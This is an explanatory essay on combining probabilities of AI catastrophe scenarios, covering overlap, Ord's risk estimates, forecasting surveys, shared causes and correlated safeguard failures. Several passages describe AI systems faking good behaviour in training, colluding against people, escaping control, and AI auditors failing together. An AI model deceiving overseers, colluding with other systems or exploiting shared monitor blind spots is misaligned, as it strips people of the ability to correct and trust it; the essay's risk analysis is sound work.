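Scenario B adds much more to the chance of a catastrophe than to the chance of a permanent outcome. If A and B are independent, preventing all catastrophic misuse would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 17.2% to 10%, but the chance of a permanent outcome only from 9.4% to 9.0%. B is still important, because a disaster from which humanity recovers could kill a billion people. A government therefore has to decide which of the two totals it wants to reduce before it can decide how much to spend on B.

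### Counting each future under its first cause

People often want to know how much of the total comes from each scenario. If scenarios overlap, their separate probabilities add up to more than the total, so they can't be treated as shares of it. First-cause counting solves this by assigning each future to whichever scenario happens first.

Suppose that control fails first in five of the eight futures with both A and B, and misuse comes first in the other three. These figures are also invented.

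| First scenario to strike | Futures with that scenario alone | Futures with both | Share of 1,000 futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: loss of control | 92 | 5 | 9.7% |
| B: catastrophic misuse | 72 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Total | 164 | 8 | 17.2% |

The shares now add up exactly, however A and B are related. But eliminating A could lower the total by less than A's share. Here it would prevent a catastrophe in 92 futures, not 97, because misuse would still happen in the other five.

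The method also needs a rule for disasters with several causes. EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change raising international tensions, which then trigger an AI race. If the race ends in disaster, an analyst could assign it to climate change or to AI. One consistent rule is to assign it to whichever first meets the definition of a catastrophe. The disaster would then count as an AI catastrophe unless climate change had already become a catastrophe.

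Human extinction can happen only once, so the chance that AI causes it and the chance that a pandemic causes it should add up without overlap. But people tend to estimate how likely each danger is to kill everyone if nothing else does so first, and those estimates often overlap.

Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone this century if the other doesn't strike first. Humanity has a 25% chance of escaping both, so the chance of extinction is 75%, not the 100% we would get by adding the two probabilities. If each danger is equally likely to strike first, each one's share of the total is 37.5%. Adding causes a much smaller error when the dangers are less likely. For two dangers at 10% each, the sum is 20% and the correct figure is 19%.

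Another way to avoid the problem is to estimate each scenario's probability assuming that none of the scenarios above it on the list happens. Multiplying the chances that each scenario doesn't happen then gives the exact probability that none does, even if the scenarios are not independent, as it does for a list of survival stories. For example, suppose 40 of the 80 futures with misuse also contain a loss of control. The other 40 are among the 900 futures without a loss of control, so the chance of misuse given no loss of control is 4.4%. The total is 1 − 0.90 × 0.956, or 14%, which matches 100 + 80 − 40 futures out of 1,000.

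A recovery probability can contain the same hidden assumption. If A and B are independent, 8 of the 80 futures with misuse also contain a loss of control. If 60% of those 8 end in a permanent outcome, as futures with a loss of control do on average, that makes 4.8 permanent outcomes. But a 95% recovery probability for B implies only 4 among all 80. The analyst probably assumed that AI otherwise stays under control, and estimated recovery only from the effects of the misuse itself.

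If 5% of the 72 futures with misuse alone also end badly, the recovery probability across all 80 is about 89.5%. The combined total is still between 9.0% and 9.4%, because the additional permanent outcomes are already counted in A's 6%.

### Does Ord's list add up to one in six?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of eleven causes would lead to an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years. He defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Michael Aird's database of published estimates (Aird 2020) includes most of Ord's figures, and Aird discusses several others in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

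| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
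| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% |
| **Ord's total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |
| Sum of the eleven | 1 in 5.3 | 19.0% |
| Total if the eleven are independent | 1 in 5.6 | 17.8% |

Ord's total of 1 in 6, or 16.7%, passes the basic test because it lies between the largest single estimate, 10%, and the sum of the estimates, 19.0%. The result under independence, 17.8%, also rounds to 1 in 6, while the sum rounds to 1 in 5. Ord expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated, according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reviewers' notes on the book. Positive correlation would normally make the total somewhat lower than under independence, so 16.7% fits his views well.

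The difference of about one percentage point doesn't reliably show how much correlation he had in mind, because his estimates are too uncertain. He says each could easily be three times too high or too low. Under independence, changing the AI estimate alone by that much could put the total anywhere from 12% to 36%. Aird suspects that even a factor of three understates the uncertainty.

Aird also points out that Ord doesn't say exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It may or may not include deliberate misuse or a slow slide into AI control. Someone who added their own estimate for misuse to Ord's total could therefore count some disasters twice.

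Adding war between great powers as a twelfth cause would create the same problem. Ord estimates that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if people knew that no such war would happen. A tenth of one in six is about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the causes in the table contribute. But much of the danger from such a war would come from making the listed catastrophes more likely, so the estimates for those catastrophes should already include it.

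A single total also treats all the outcomes it covers as equally bad. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* (2022) defends this on the grounds that the difference in value between extinction and permanent collapse is small compared with how far both fall short of a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. It makes an exception for futures so full of suffering that they would be much worse than extinction. Anyone who thinks such futures are a serious possibility should give their probability separately. Anyone who thinks a comfortable but powerless future, as in scenario C, is much better than extinction should also give the probability of that future separately.

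### Checking the tournament

The forecasts from the 2022 tournament raise a different problem, because the estimates for individual causes account for only part of the total. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes. The medians for three of the main causes were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, which add up to 0.46%, less than half the total. The median expert gave 6% overall, but only 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war, which leaves almost 2.5 percentage points for everything else.

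Overlap can't explain this, because it makes a total smaller than the sum. For the superforecasters, other causes would have to contribute at least 0.54%, which is more than AI does. That seems a lot for natural disasters and diseases, although participants may also have allowed for dangers that nobody has thought of.

Medians can also produce a gap like this when every participant is consistent. For example, three forecasters might consider three mutually exclusive causes, each giving 3% to a different cause and 0.1% to the other two. Every forecaster's total is then 3.2%, and so is the median total. But the median for each cause is 0.1%, and those medians add up to only 0.3%.

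The tournament was less extreme than this because, as the Forecasting Research Institute found, participants who were more worried about one danger tended to be more worried about others. If participants had ranked in the same order for every cause, the same person would have given the median estimate each time, and the medians would have added up correctly. The correlation wasn't perfect, so medians could still explain part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. An organizer could find out by checking whether each person's total lies between their largest estimate and the sum of their estimates.

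The 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks has a similar gap. Its median for extinction from all causes was 19%, according to Aird's database. Seven of its medians for separate causes add up to 13.6%:

- superintelligent AI: 5%
- nanotechnology weapons: 5%
- an engineered pandemic: 2%
- nuclear wars: 1%
- a nanotechnology accident: 0.5%
- a natural pandemic: 0.05%
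- nuclear terrorism: 0.03%

Again, participants may have been thinking of causes outside this list, or the medians may not add up even though people's own answers did.

For the tournament's broader event, the death of more than a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters gave 2.13% for AI and 9% for all causes. If these figures came from one consistent person, the chance of a catastrophe from some other cause would have to be at least 6.87%. The AI figure equaled 24% of their total for catastrophe but 38% of their total for extinction, so the other dangers seem to have resembled scenario B, adding more to the chance of a catastrophe than to the chance of a permanent outcome. The experts' forecasts don't show this pattern, since their percentages were 60% for catastrophe and 50% for extinction.

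Two sets of estimates can each be internally consistent and still rank the same risks differently. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas in the superforecasters' median estimates, nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Existential catastrophe covers more outcomes than extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

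### Why the value of removing one risk depends on the others

If A and B are independent, eliminating A lowers the total by

P(A) × (1 − P(B))

When either of two dangers could cause a catastrophe, eliminating one helps only in futures where the other doesn't happen anyway. Ord discusses such effects, which can be large when a risk is high, in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Suppose one independent danger has a 90% chance of destroying humanity and another has a 10% chance, for a total of 91%. Eliminating the smaller danger lowers the total by one percentage point, to 90%, while eliminating the larger lowers it by 81 points, to 10%. Eliminating the larger danger therefore reduces the total risk 81 times as much, although that danger is only nine times as likely.

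Eliminating one danger also makes it more valuable to eliminate the other. Once the 90% danger is gone, eliminating the 10% danger lowers the total by ten percentage points instead of one. Someone who is almost certain that AI will kill everyone might see little point in preventing pandemics, but would have far more reason to prevent them after a breakthrough in AI safety.

This can affect which problem a person should work on. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* recommends choosing the cause where you would reduce the total risk most, even if you could reduce another individual risk by more. For example, suppose AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity and pandemics, independently, have a 2% chance. Someone who could lower either the pandemic risk by 1.5 percentage points or the AI risk by one point should choose AI, because that would lower the total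 by 0.98 points instead of 0.75.

These results assume independence, which may be wrong. The notes on Ord's chapter describe a check that he recommends: repeat the calculation assuming that the risks are independent, then that they are as positively correlated as possible, and then that they are as negatively correlated as possible. For onset in the invented example, this gives:

| Relation between A and B | Chance of A or B | Fall if A is eliminated | Fall if B is eliminated |
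|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 18% | 10 points | 8 points |
| They are independent | 17.2% | 9.2 points | 7.2 points |
| B happens only where A does | 10% | 2 points | 0 points |

Eliminating A is better in every row, so a government that could eliminate only one scenario, at the same cost, could choose A without knowing how the two are related. It would need that information to decide whether eliminating B was worth the money. The table assumes that eliminating one scenario doesn't change the probability of the other, which may not be true of a real policy.

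### How people divide the money

Most people seem to find this kind of problem difficult. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked online volunteers in the United States to imagine running an organization that works to prevent human extinction, with $100 million to divide among projects against three independent disasters. The volunteers saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. Their aim was to minimize the chance that any of the three would happen. The results cover the 2,072 participants who completed the experiments and passed an attention check.

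The chance of surviving every disaster is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so a small increase in one chance can help more than a large increase in another. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9% gives a total of 3.6% (0.09 × 0.40), while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80).

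Elga and colleagues proved that the best division depends on a ratio for each disaster: the chance of surviving it divided by how much the whole budget would raise that chance. Disasters with lower ratios should get more money. If k disasters receive money, each one's share of the budget is

1/k + (average ratio of those k disasters − its own ratio)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chances of surviving two disasters are 20% and 40%, and that spending the whole budget on either one would raise its survival chance by 40 percentage points. The ratios of survival chance to possible increase are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75. The first disaster's ratio is 0.25 below the average, so it should get 0.5 + 0.25, or 75% of the budget, and the second should get 25%. Both survival chances then become 50%, and the chance of surviving both is 25%. Dividing the money equally gives 24%, as does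 spending it all on the first disaster.

Participants divided their money more evenly than they should have. They averaged 1.03 on a measure of evenness that runs from 0, when all the money goes to one disaster, to about 1.10, when each of the three gets a third. The best divisions averaged 0.83. Participants generally gave more to disasters where money would achieve more, but not enough to those that humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple rule that Elga and colleagues fitted to the choices, participants gave the effect of money about 80% of the weight it should have had, and the chance of survival only about 27%.

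The participants don't seem to have added the survival chances instead of multiplying them. Anyone who did that would have spent the whole budget on the disaster where spending raised the chance of survival most, and this didn't match the participants' choices well.

Elga and colleagues then presented the same problems in two new ways. The first described how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster. The second also showed how many times the whole budget would multiply that chance, which gives the information in the ratio more directly. Neither led to better choices. In the version with the multiplying factors, 59% of people failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

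The researchers therefore suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so that they don't have to combine the effects of separate projects in their heads. The study tested members of the public, and policymakers might be better at combining these effects.

The disasters in the experiment were also much more likely than most people think real ones are. A commenter in an online discussion of the study argued that adding the reductions works well enough when every risk is 10% or less. Elga (2025) largely agreed. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance does only 10% more good than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80%, it does about 24% more good. In the invented example, lowering A by one percentage point reduces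 the chance of a catastrophe by 0.92 points, and lowering B by one point reduces it by 0.90. The effect matters mainly to people who think at least one danger is very likely to destroy humanity.

Dividing money roughly evenly may also be more sensible in practice than it was in the experiment. Elga and colleagues assumed that each extra dollar spent on a disaster would do as much good as the one before. They acknowledge that returns usually diminish, which is a reason to spread money across disasters. Ord recommends dividing the world's resources among risks in proportion to how much each contributes to the total risk, if they are equally easy to reduce or nobody knows which is easier. *A critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's mathematics for combining risks but objects that he doesn't justify this rule and that its apparent source presents it only as a conjecture. It also argues that some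 risks are probably much easier to reduce than others. For example, scientists understand pandemics much better than they understand how AI might escape human control.

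## Allowing for shared causes

Several of the totals so far assume that scenarios A and B are independent, but they probably aren't. Two events are dependent if learning that one happened should change your estimate of the other. Dependence often comes from a shared cause, a condition that makes several disasters or safeguard failures more likely at once. In the invented example, allowing for shared causes barely changes the chance that some catastrophe begins, but it has a much larger effect on the chance that several safeguards all fail.

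### Where dependence comes from

Companies or countries racing to build the most capable AI have less time to test whether they can control it and to stop criminals from misusing it. Racing therefore raises the chance of both A and B. It also makes a ban harder to agree on because, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, no competitor can stop the race alone.

Weak institutions have a similar effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factor" for a condition that might never cause extinction itself but weakens humanity's defences against many dangers. Examples include bad global governance and a war that stays regional but leaves governments unwilling to cooperate on anything else.

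Faster AI progress gives everyone less time to prepare, but not all of its effects increase the risk. Touzet and colleagues note that more capable AI could improve both cyberattacks and the defences against them.

One scenario can also trigger another. For example, terrorists who steal an AI system and remove its protections might lose control of it. Repeated attempts at the same attack can be linked too. Touzet and colleagues describe criminals who learn from 100 failed phishing attempts, which makes the next one more likely to work. A model that treats every attempt as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

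The analyst's uncertainty can make two events dependent even when neither affects the other. If a coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, the first toss doesn't affect the second, but anyone who sees the first result knows what the second will be. Similarly, nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If terrorists caused a catastrophe with an AI system whose safeguards everyone had trusted, that would suggest the problem is harder than people thought, and an analyst should raise the estimated probability of loss of control too.

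Dependence can also be negative, when one disaster makes another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody sees a reason to halt AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned further development in time. Cappelen and colleagues suggest "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one avoids harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

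### A model with two worlds

A simple way to include a shared cause is to imagine two kinds of world and make separate estimates for each. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the world is "hard", meaning that AI is difficult to make safe and people are badly prepared. Otherwise it is "easy". Within each world, A and B are independent. All the figures are invented.

| | Hard world (25% likely) | Easy world (75% likely) | Overall |
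|---|---|---|---|
| A begins | 34% | 2% | 10% |
| B begins | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Both begin | 6.8% | 0.08% | 1.8% |
| At least one begins | 47.2% | 5.9% | 16.2% |

The overall figures are averages that give the hard world a quarter of the weight. For A, the calculation is 0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 10%. The separate onset figures for A and B are therefore the same as before. The chance of both is

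0.25 × 0.34 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0176, or about 1.8%

If A and B were independent overall, the chance of both would be only 0.8%. Allowing for shared causes raises that chance and slightly lowers the chance of at least one, from 17.2% to 16.2%. The expected number of catastrophes stays the same, but more futures contain two, so slightly fewer contain any.

The model also gives correct updated probabilities when one scenario begins. Of every 80 futures in which B begins, 50 are in the hard world, so learning that B has begun raises the chance of the hard world from 25% to 62.5%, and the chance of A from 10% to 22%.

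A warning effect could cancel this out. Suppose that, within each world, A is half as likely in futures with B as it is on average, because governments respond to B with stronger safeguards. If the separate chances of A and B stay the same, the chance of both falls from 1.76% to 0.88%. That is almost the figure for independence, even though A and B are linked by both a shared cause and the warning effect. A lack of overall correlation between two dangers therefore doesn't show that they are unrelated.

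### Why the recovery estimate changes more

A shared cause matters more when a bad outcome requires several things to go wrong. A permanent outcome through scenario A requires a loss of control and then a failure to recover. Suppose recovery fails 67% of the time in the hard world and 20% of the time in the easy one. Averaged over the two worlds, it fails about 32% of the time. Multiplying the two overall averages gives

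0.10 × 0.32 = 0.032, or 3.2%

The correct calculation multiplies within each world before averaging:

0.25 × 0.34 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.060, or 6.0%

The first answer is too low because it uses the chance of recovery in a typical world, while catastrophes mostly happen in the hard world. Of every 100 losses of control, 85 begin in the hard world. Recovery fails in about 60 of the 100, which matches the 40% recovery probability in the invented example, so the 40% already accounts for the shared cause.

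The same mistake can affect every step of a step model. The earlier model of scenario A had three steps, with probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%. The table shows how those figures could arise from two possible worlds.

| Step in scenario A (all figures invented) | Hard world | Easy world | Average of the worlds | Correct figure, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI capable of escaping control | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
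| Some of it tries to escape | 95% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| The attempt grows into a catastrophe | 45% | 7% | 16.5% | 25% |
| Product | 34% | 2% | 6.6% | 10% |

An analyst who estimates each step separately will get 6.6%. The last step should be 25% instead of 16.5%, because an escape attempt is evidence of being in the hard world and raises the probability of that world from 25% to 47.5%. Yudkowsky thought Nate Silver had made the same error about Donald Trump's nomination. The two-world model can be used to calculate the size of the adjustment.

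The analyst has to judge how much the probabilities differ between the two worlds, because the model doesn't determine this. If A had a 10% chance and B an 8% chance in both worlds, their separate probabilities would be unchanged, but A and B would be independent. Two people who agree on every separate probability may therefore disagree about the size of the difference.

### Safeguards that fail together

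Suppose four layers of protection each fail half the time, and a disaster happens only if all four fail. If they are independent, that happens 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time. Now suppose each layer has a 90% failure rate in half of all worlds and a 10% failure rate in the rest. Each still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328, or about 33%

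A fifth layer of the same kind would halve the risk if the layers were independent. Here it would reduce the risk only from 33% to 30%, because in the bad worlds the new layer would nearly always fail too.

These failure rates match those of the pessimist and the strong optimist, two of the imaginary people in Cappelen and colleagues' table of survival stories. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right gives every story a 50% chance, as the moderate optimist does, but should put the chance of destruction at 33% rather than the moderate optimist's 6.25%. The method allows for this, since each figure is supposed to assume that the earlier stories have failed. The chances of failure should then be 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, because every failure makes the pessimist's view more plausible. Few people would make such large adjustments by instinct.

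The difference grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing. Even if a single cause had only a 1% chance of defeating all ten, the risk would be at least 1%, or 100 million times the figure for independence.

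### Which alignment methods share weaknesses

Dung and Mai compared seven real methods of aligning AI to see how much they overlap. Three fit easily into the way companies already train AI: rewarding answers that people rate highly (human feedback), using ratings from another AI that follows written principles (AI feedback), and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system (weak-to-strong training).

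The other four are less alike. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside an AI that correspond to concepts such as honesty. "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one.

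Dung and Mai then asked which of seven conditions could make each method fail:

- Cost: developers can't or won't accept the expense or loss of performance that the method requires.
- Jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities increase suddenly.
- Deception: AI learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
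- Spillover: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes an AI behave badly in general.
- Checking: judging an AI's work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour in new situations.

In the table, a cross means that the condition could defeat the method, and a question mark means that Dung and Mai were unsure.

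| Method | Cost | Jumps | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong training | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
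| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

The three cheap methods have almost the same weaknesses, so using all of them provides much less protection than three independent layers would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other, since only dangerous generalization could make both fail. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the conditions that could make the cheap methods fail, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would pay for them and risk falling behind. Besides shortening safety testing, racing could therefore push developers towards the methods most likely to fail together.

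Dung and Mai recommend often favouring a less reliable method if its failures are less closely linked to those of existing methods. Suppose a developer's main method fails 10% of the time. One possible backup also fails 10% of the time overall, but it fails in 80% of the cases where the main method does, so the two fail together 8% of the time. Another backup fails 30% of the time, but independently of the main method, so the two fail together only 3% of the time, which makes it a much better choice despite being less reliable on its own.

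Their table doesn't contain the numbers needed for such a calculation. It shows whether a condition could defeat a method, but not how likely the condition is or how often the method would then fail. Two methods that share six weaknesses might rarely fail together if all six conditions were rare. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory, and they leave out monitoring and government controls, which might fail for quite different reasons.

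### Measuring how often AI systems fail together

Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, and researchers can measure how often these systems make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

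Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, written r, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli found that the difficulty of the sentence pairs, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

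This problem could grow as AI improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more closely correlated errors. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct relationship between them.

Software engineers have met a similar problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Later theory explained that this can happen without any shared code because some inputs are hard for everyone, much as every safeguard is more likely to fail in the hard world. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repetition of the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, which also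 found many shared failures.

Shared errors also affect AI-generated risk estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. SaferAI's five simulated experts all came from one model, so their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right.

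### Common-cause factors

Nuclear engineers have long had to allow for backup equipment failing for the same reason as the equipment it backs up. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes several ways to do this. The simplest uses a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables all its backups.

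Suppose, using invented figures, that a power station has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 1% of the time, and that the beta factor is 5%. A common cause disables both generators 0.05 × 1%, or 0.05%, of the time. Separate failures coincide (0.95 × 1%)², or about 0.009%, of the time. The total of 0.059% is almost six times the 0.01% we would get if all failures were independent. A third generator would reduce the total only to 0.050%, because the common cause would disable it too.

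The NRC's own models use "alpha factors", which also cover causes that disable some of the components but not all. Analysts can calculate them directly from records:

α(k) = failure events that disabled exactly k components / all failure events in the group

If a group of three generators has had 100 recorded failure events, and two of those disabled all three, α(3) is 2%. The method's strength is that it estimates dependence from observed failures rather than from someone's impression of how similar the generators are.

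The handbook's models mostly cover duplicate components within one system, partly because that is how the nuclear industry collects its data. But different kinds of component can also fail from a shared cause. In 1998, the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee had packing failures in both its motor-driven and its turbine-driven feedwater pumps, which are meant to back each other up. The handbook advises analysts to treat such links as an uncertainty rather than model them explicitly, because the data are too limited. The problem is worse for safeguards against an AI catastrophe, because they are often of very different kinds and nobody has any records of them failing together in a catastrophe.

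Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, nevertheless apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They start from Kohli's finding that nine models are worth about two votes. If each AI misses 10% of faults, this implies a beta factor of up to 46%, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that an engineering standard expects for electronic systems of different designs. At 46%, a fault would have a 4.9% chance of getting past both the first AI and a second. Adding more AI auditors could not bring that below 4.6%, but replacing the second AI with a truly independent auditor would bring it down to 1%.

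Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that Kohli's models judged sentences rather than auditing AI systems, and that 4.6% is the highest floor consistent with the data. The real floor might be much lower, because the correlation between pairs of auditors doesn't determine how often an unlimited number of them would all fail. Their estimates for other cases, such as a 90% beta factor for an auditor from the same model family, are assumptions. The method can therefore suggest that several AI auditors provide less protection than they seem to, but it can't yet measure the difference.

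### Copulas

Insurers often need to know how two losses of varying size are related, such as storm damage to houses and to cars. For this they can use a copula, a formula that describes how the losses vary together separately from how large each one tends to be. It first replaces each loss with its rank. A loss at the 99th percentile is worse than 99% of losses of its kind, whether that means $1 million or $1 billion. The copula C then gives the chance that both losses stay below chosen levels:

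P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(P(X ≤ x), P(Y ≤ y))

If the losses are independent, C multiplies the two probabilities. In the invented example, let x and y be the levels of harm at which loss of control and misuse become catastrophes. The chance of staying below the relevant level is 90% for A and 92% for B. An independent copula gives a 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% chance that neither catastrophe begins, while the two-world model gives 83.8%.

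This approach lets an analyst revise the estimate for one danger without rebuilding the rest of the model. Choosing the copula is difficult, however, because two copulas can give similar estimates for ordinary years but different estimates of how often both losses are extreme in the same year. Extreme years are rare, so past data are least helpful where the choice matters most. Touzet and colleagues call this difficulty the main drawback, though they also find that most published attempts to quantify AI risk account too little for dependence of any kind.

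Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, shows how copulas could be applied to AI in a supply chain. A company forecasts demand, collects goods in a warehouse and delivers them, and an AI failure at one stage can cause trouble at the next. Because there are few data on AI failures, Perrier borrows a "lookalike" distribution from something similar, such as the performance of older warehouse robots. The analyst then adds a small probability of an extreme failure that the older robots never had, and adjusts that probability as the company gains experience.

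This is reasonable for a warehouse, where mistakes happen often enough to correct the model. For a global catastrophe, the small added probability is what the analyst wants to know, and nobody can learn from experience in time to correct the model. The copula would have the same problem, since nobody has observed one AI catastrophe, let alone how often two occur together. Copulas and common-cause factors are best used here to work out what an assumption about dependence implies. An analyst can try weak, moderate and strong dependence and see whether the conclusion changes.

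### When two catastrophes coincide

A shared cause makes it more likely that two catastrophes will strike close together, and humanity may find it harder to recover from both than from either alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so by itself. They give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to Tenerife that the airport could no longer keep taxiing planes off the take-off runway, so the attack removed a safeguard against a completely different kind of accident.

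Something similar could happen if A and B struck together. A pandemic could kill or isolate the engineers who would have to shut down a rogue AI, and shutting down the internet to contain the AI would cut off the researchers developing a vaccine. Sienicki and Sienicki add that preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one may require the same resources. A government that had used up much of its emergency supplies and public trust on the pandemic would have less of both for dealing with the AI.

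Suppose the recovery probabilities in the invented example, 40% for A and 95% for B, are the chances of recovering from each catastrophe alone. If the second catastrophe didn't make recovery from the first any harder, the chance of recovering from both would be 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. At the other extreme, the chance of recovering from both would be zero.

| Chance of a permanent outcome through A or B (invented) | A and B independent | Two-world model |
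|---|---|---|
| 38% chance of recovering from both | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| No chance of recovering from both | 6.7% | 7.0% |

Compounding adds at most 0.3 percentage points if A and B are independent and 0.7 points in the two-world model, where they coincide more than twice as often. Both increases are small because most catastrophes happen alone. They would be larger if one catastrophe often triggered the other. For example, if half of misuse catastrophes also involved a loss of control, both would happen in 4% of futures instead of 1.8%.

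Two catastrophes don't always make each other worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that travel restrictions during a pandemic might also hinder a malicious group. An analyst who thinks two catastrophes are likely to coincide should therefore estimate the chance of recovering from both together directly, because it can't be calculated from the two separate recovery probabilities.

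## Reporting an estimate and using it in policy

An analyst reporting a combined estimate can easily leave out details that readers need to interpret it. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed up the survey by Saeri and colleagues as a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions within five years. That summary omits the experts' assumption that existing practices would continue, and the fact that a loss of $100 billion was enough to count even if nobody died.

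Critics of these numbers make similar mistakes. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) attacked Hubinger's estimate but gave its deadline as 2030, when Hubinger had written "within the next decade". If the risk is the same each year, a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years implies only about a 4% chance over the first four.

### What a usable report contains

A reader should be able to tell from the report alone which event each number describes, and to recalculate the total with different inputs. The table lists what to include, with entries for the invented example. The time horizon and death toll are also invented.

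| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Catastrophe: AI causes the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. Permanent outcome: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human influence |
| Time horizon | The catastrophe, or the loss of influence in C, happens within 25 years. Permanent consequences of a catastrophe count whenever they come |
| Assumed policies | Governments and companies continue their existing practices |
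| Scenarios | A (loss of control), B (catastrophic misuse) and C (gradual disempowerment), with no allowance for others |
| Onset | A 10%, B 8%, at least one of them 16% |
| Recovery probability | A 40%, B 95% |
| Total for permanent outcomes | 9% to 10%, including 3 percentage points from C |
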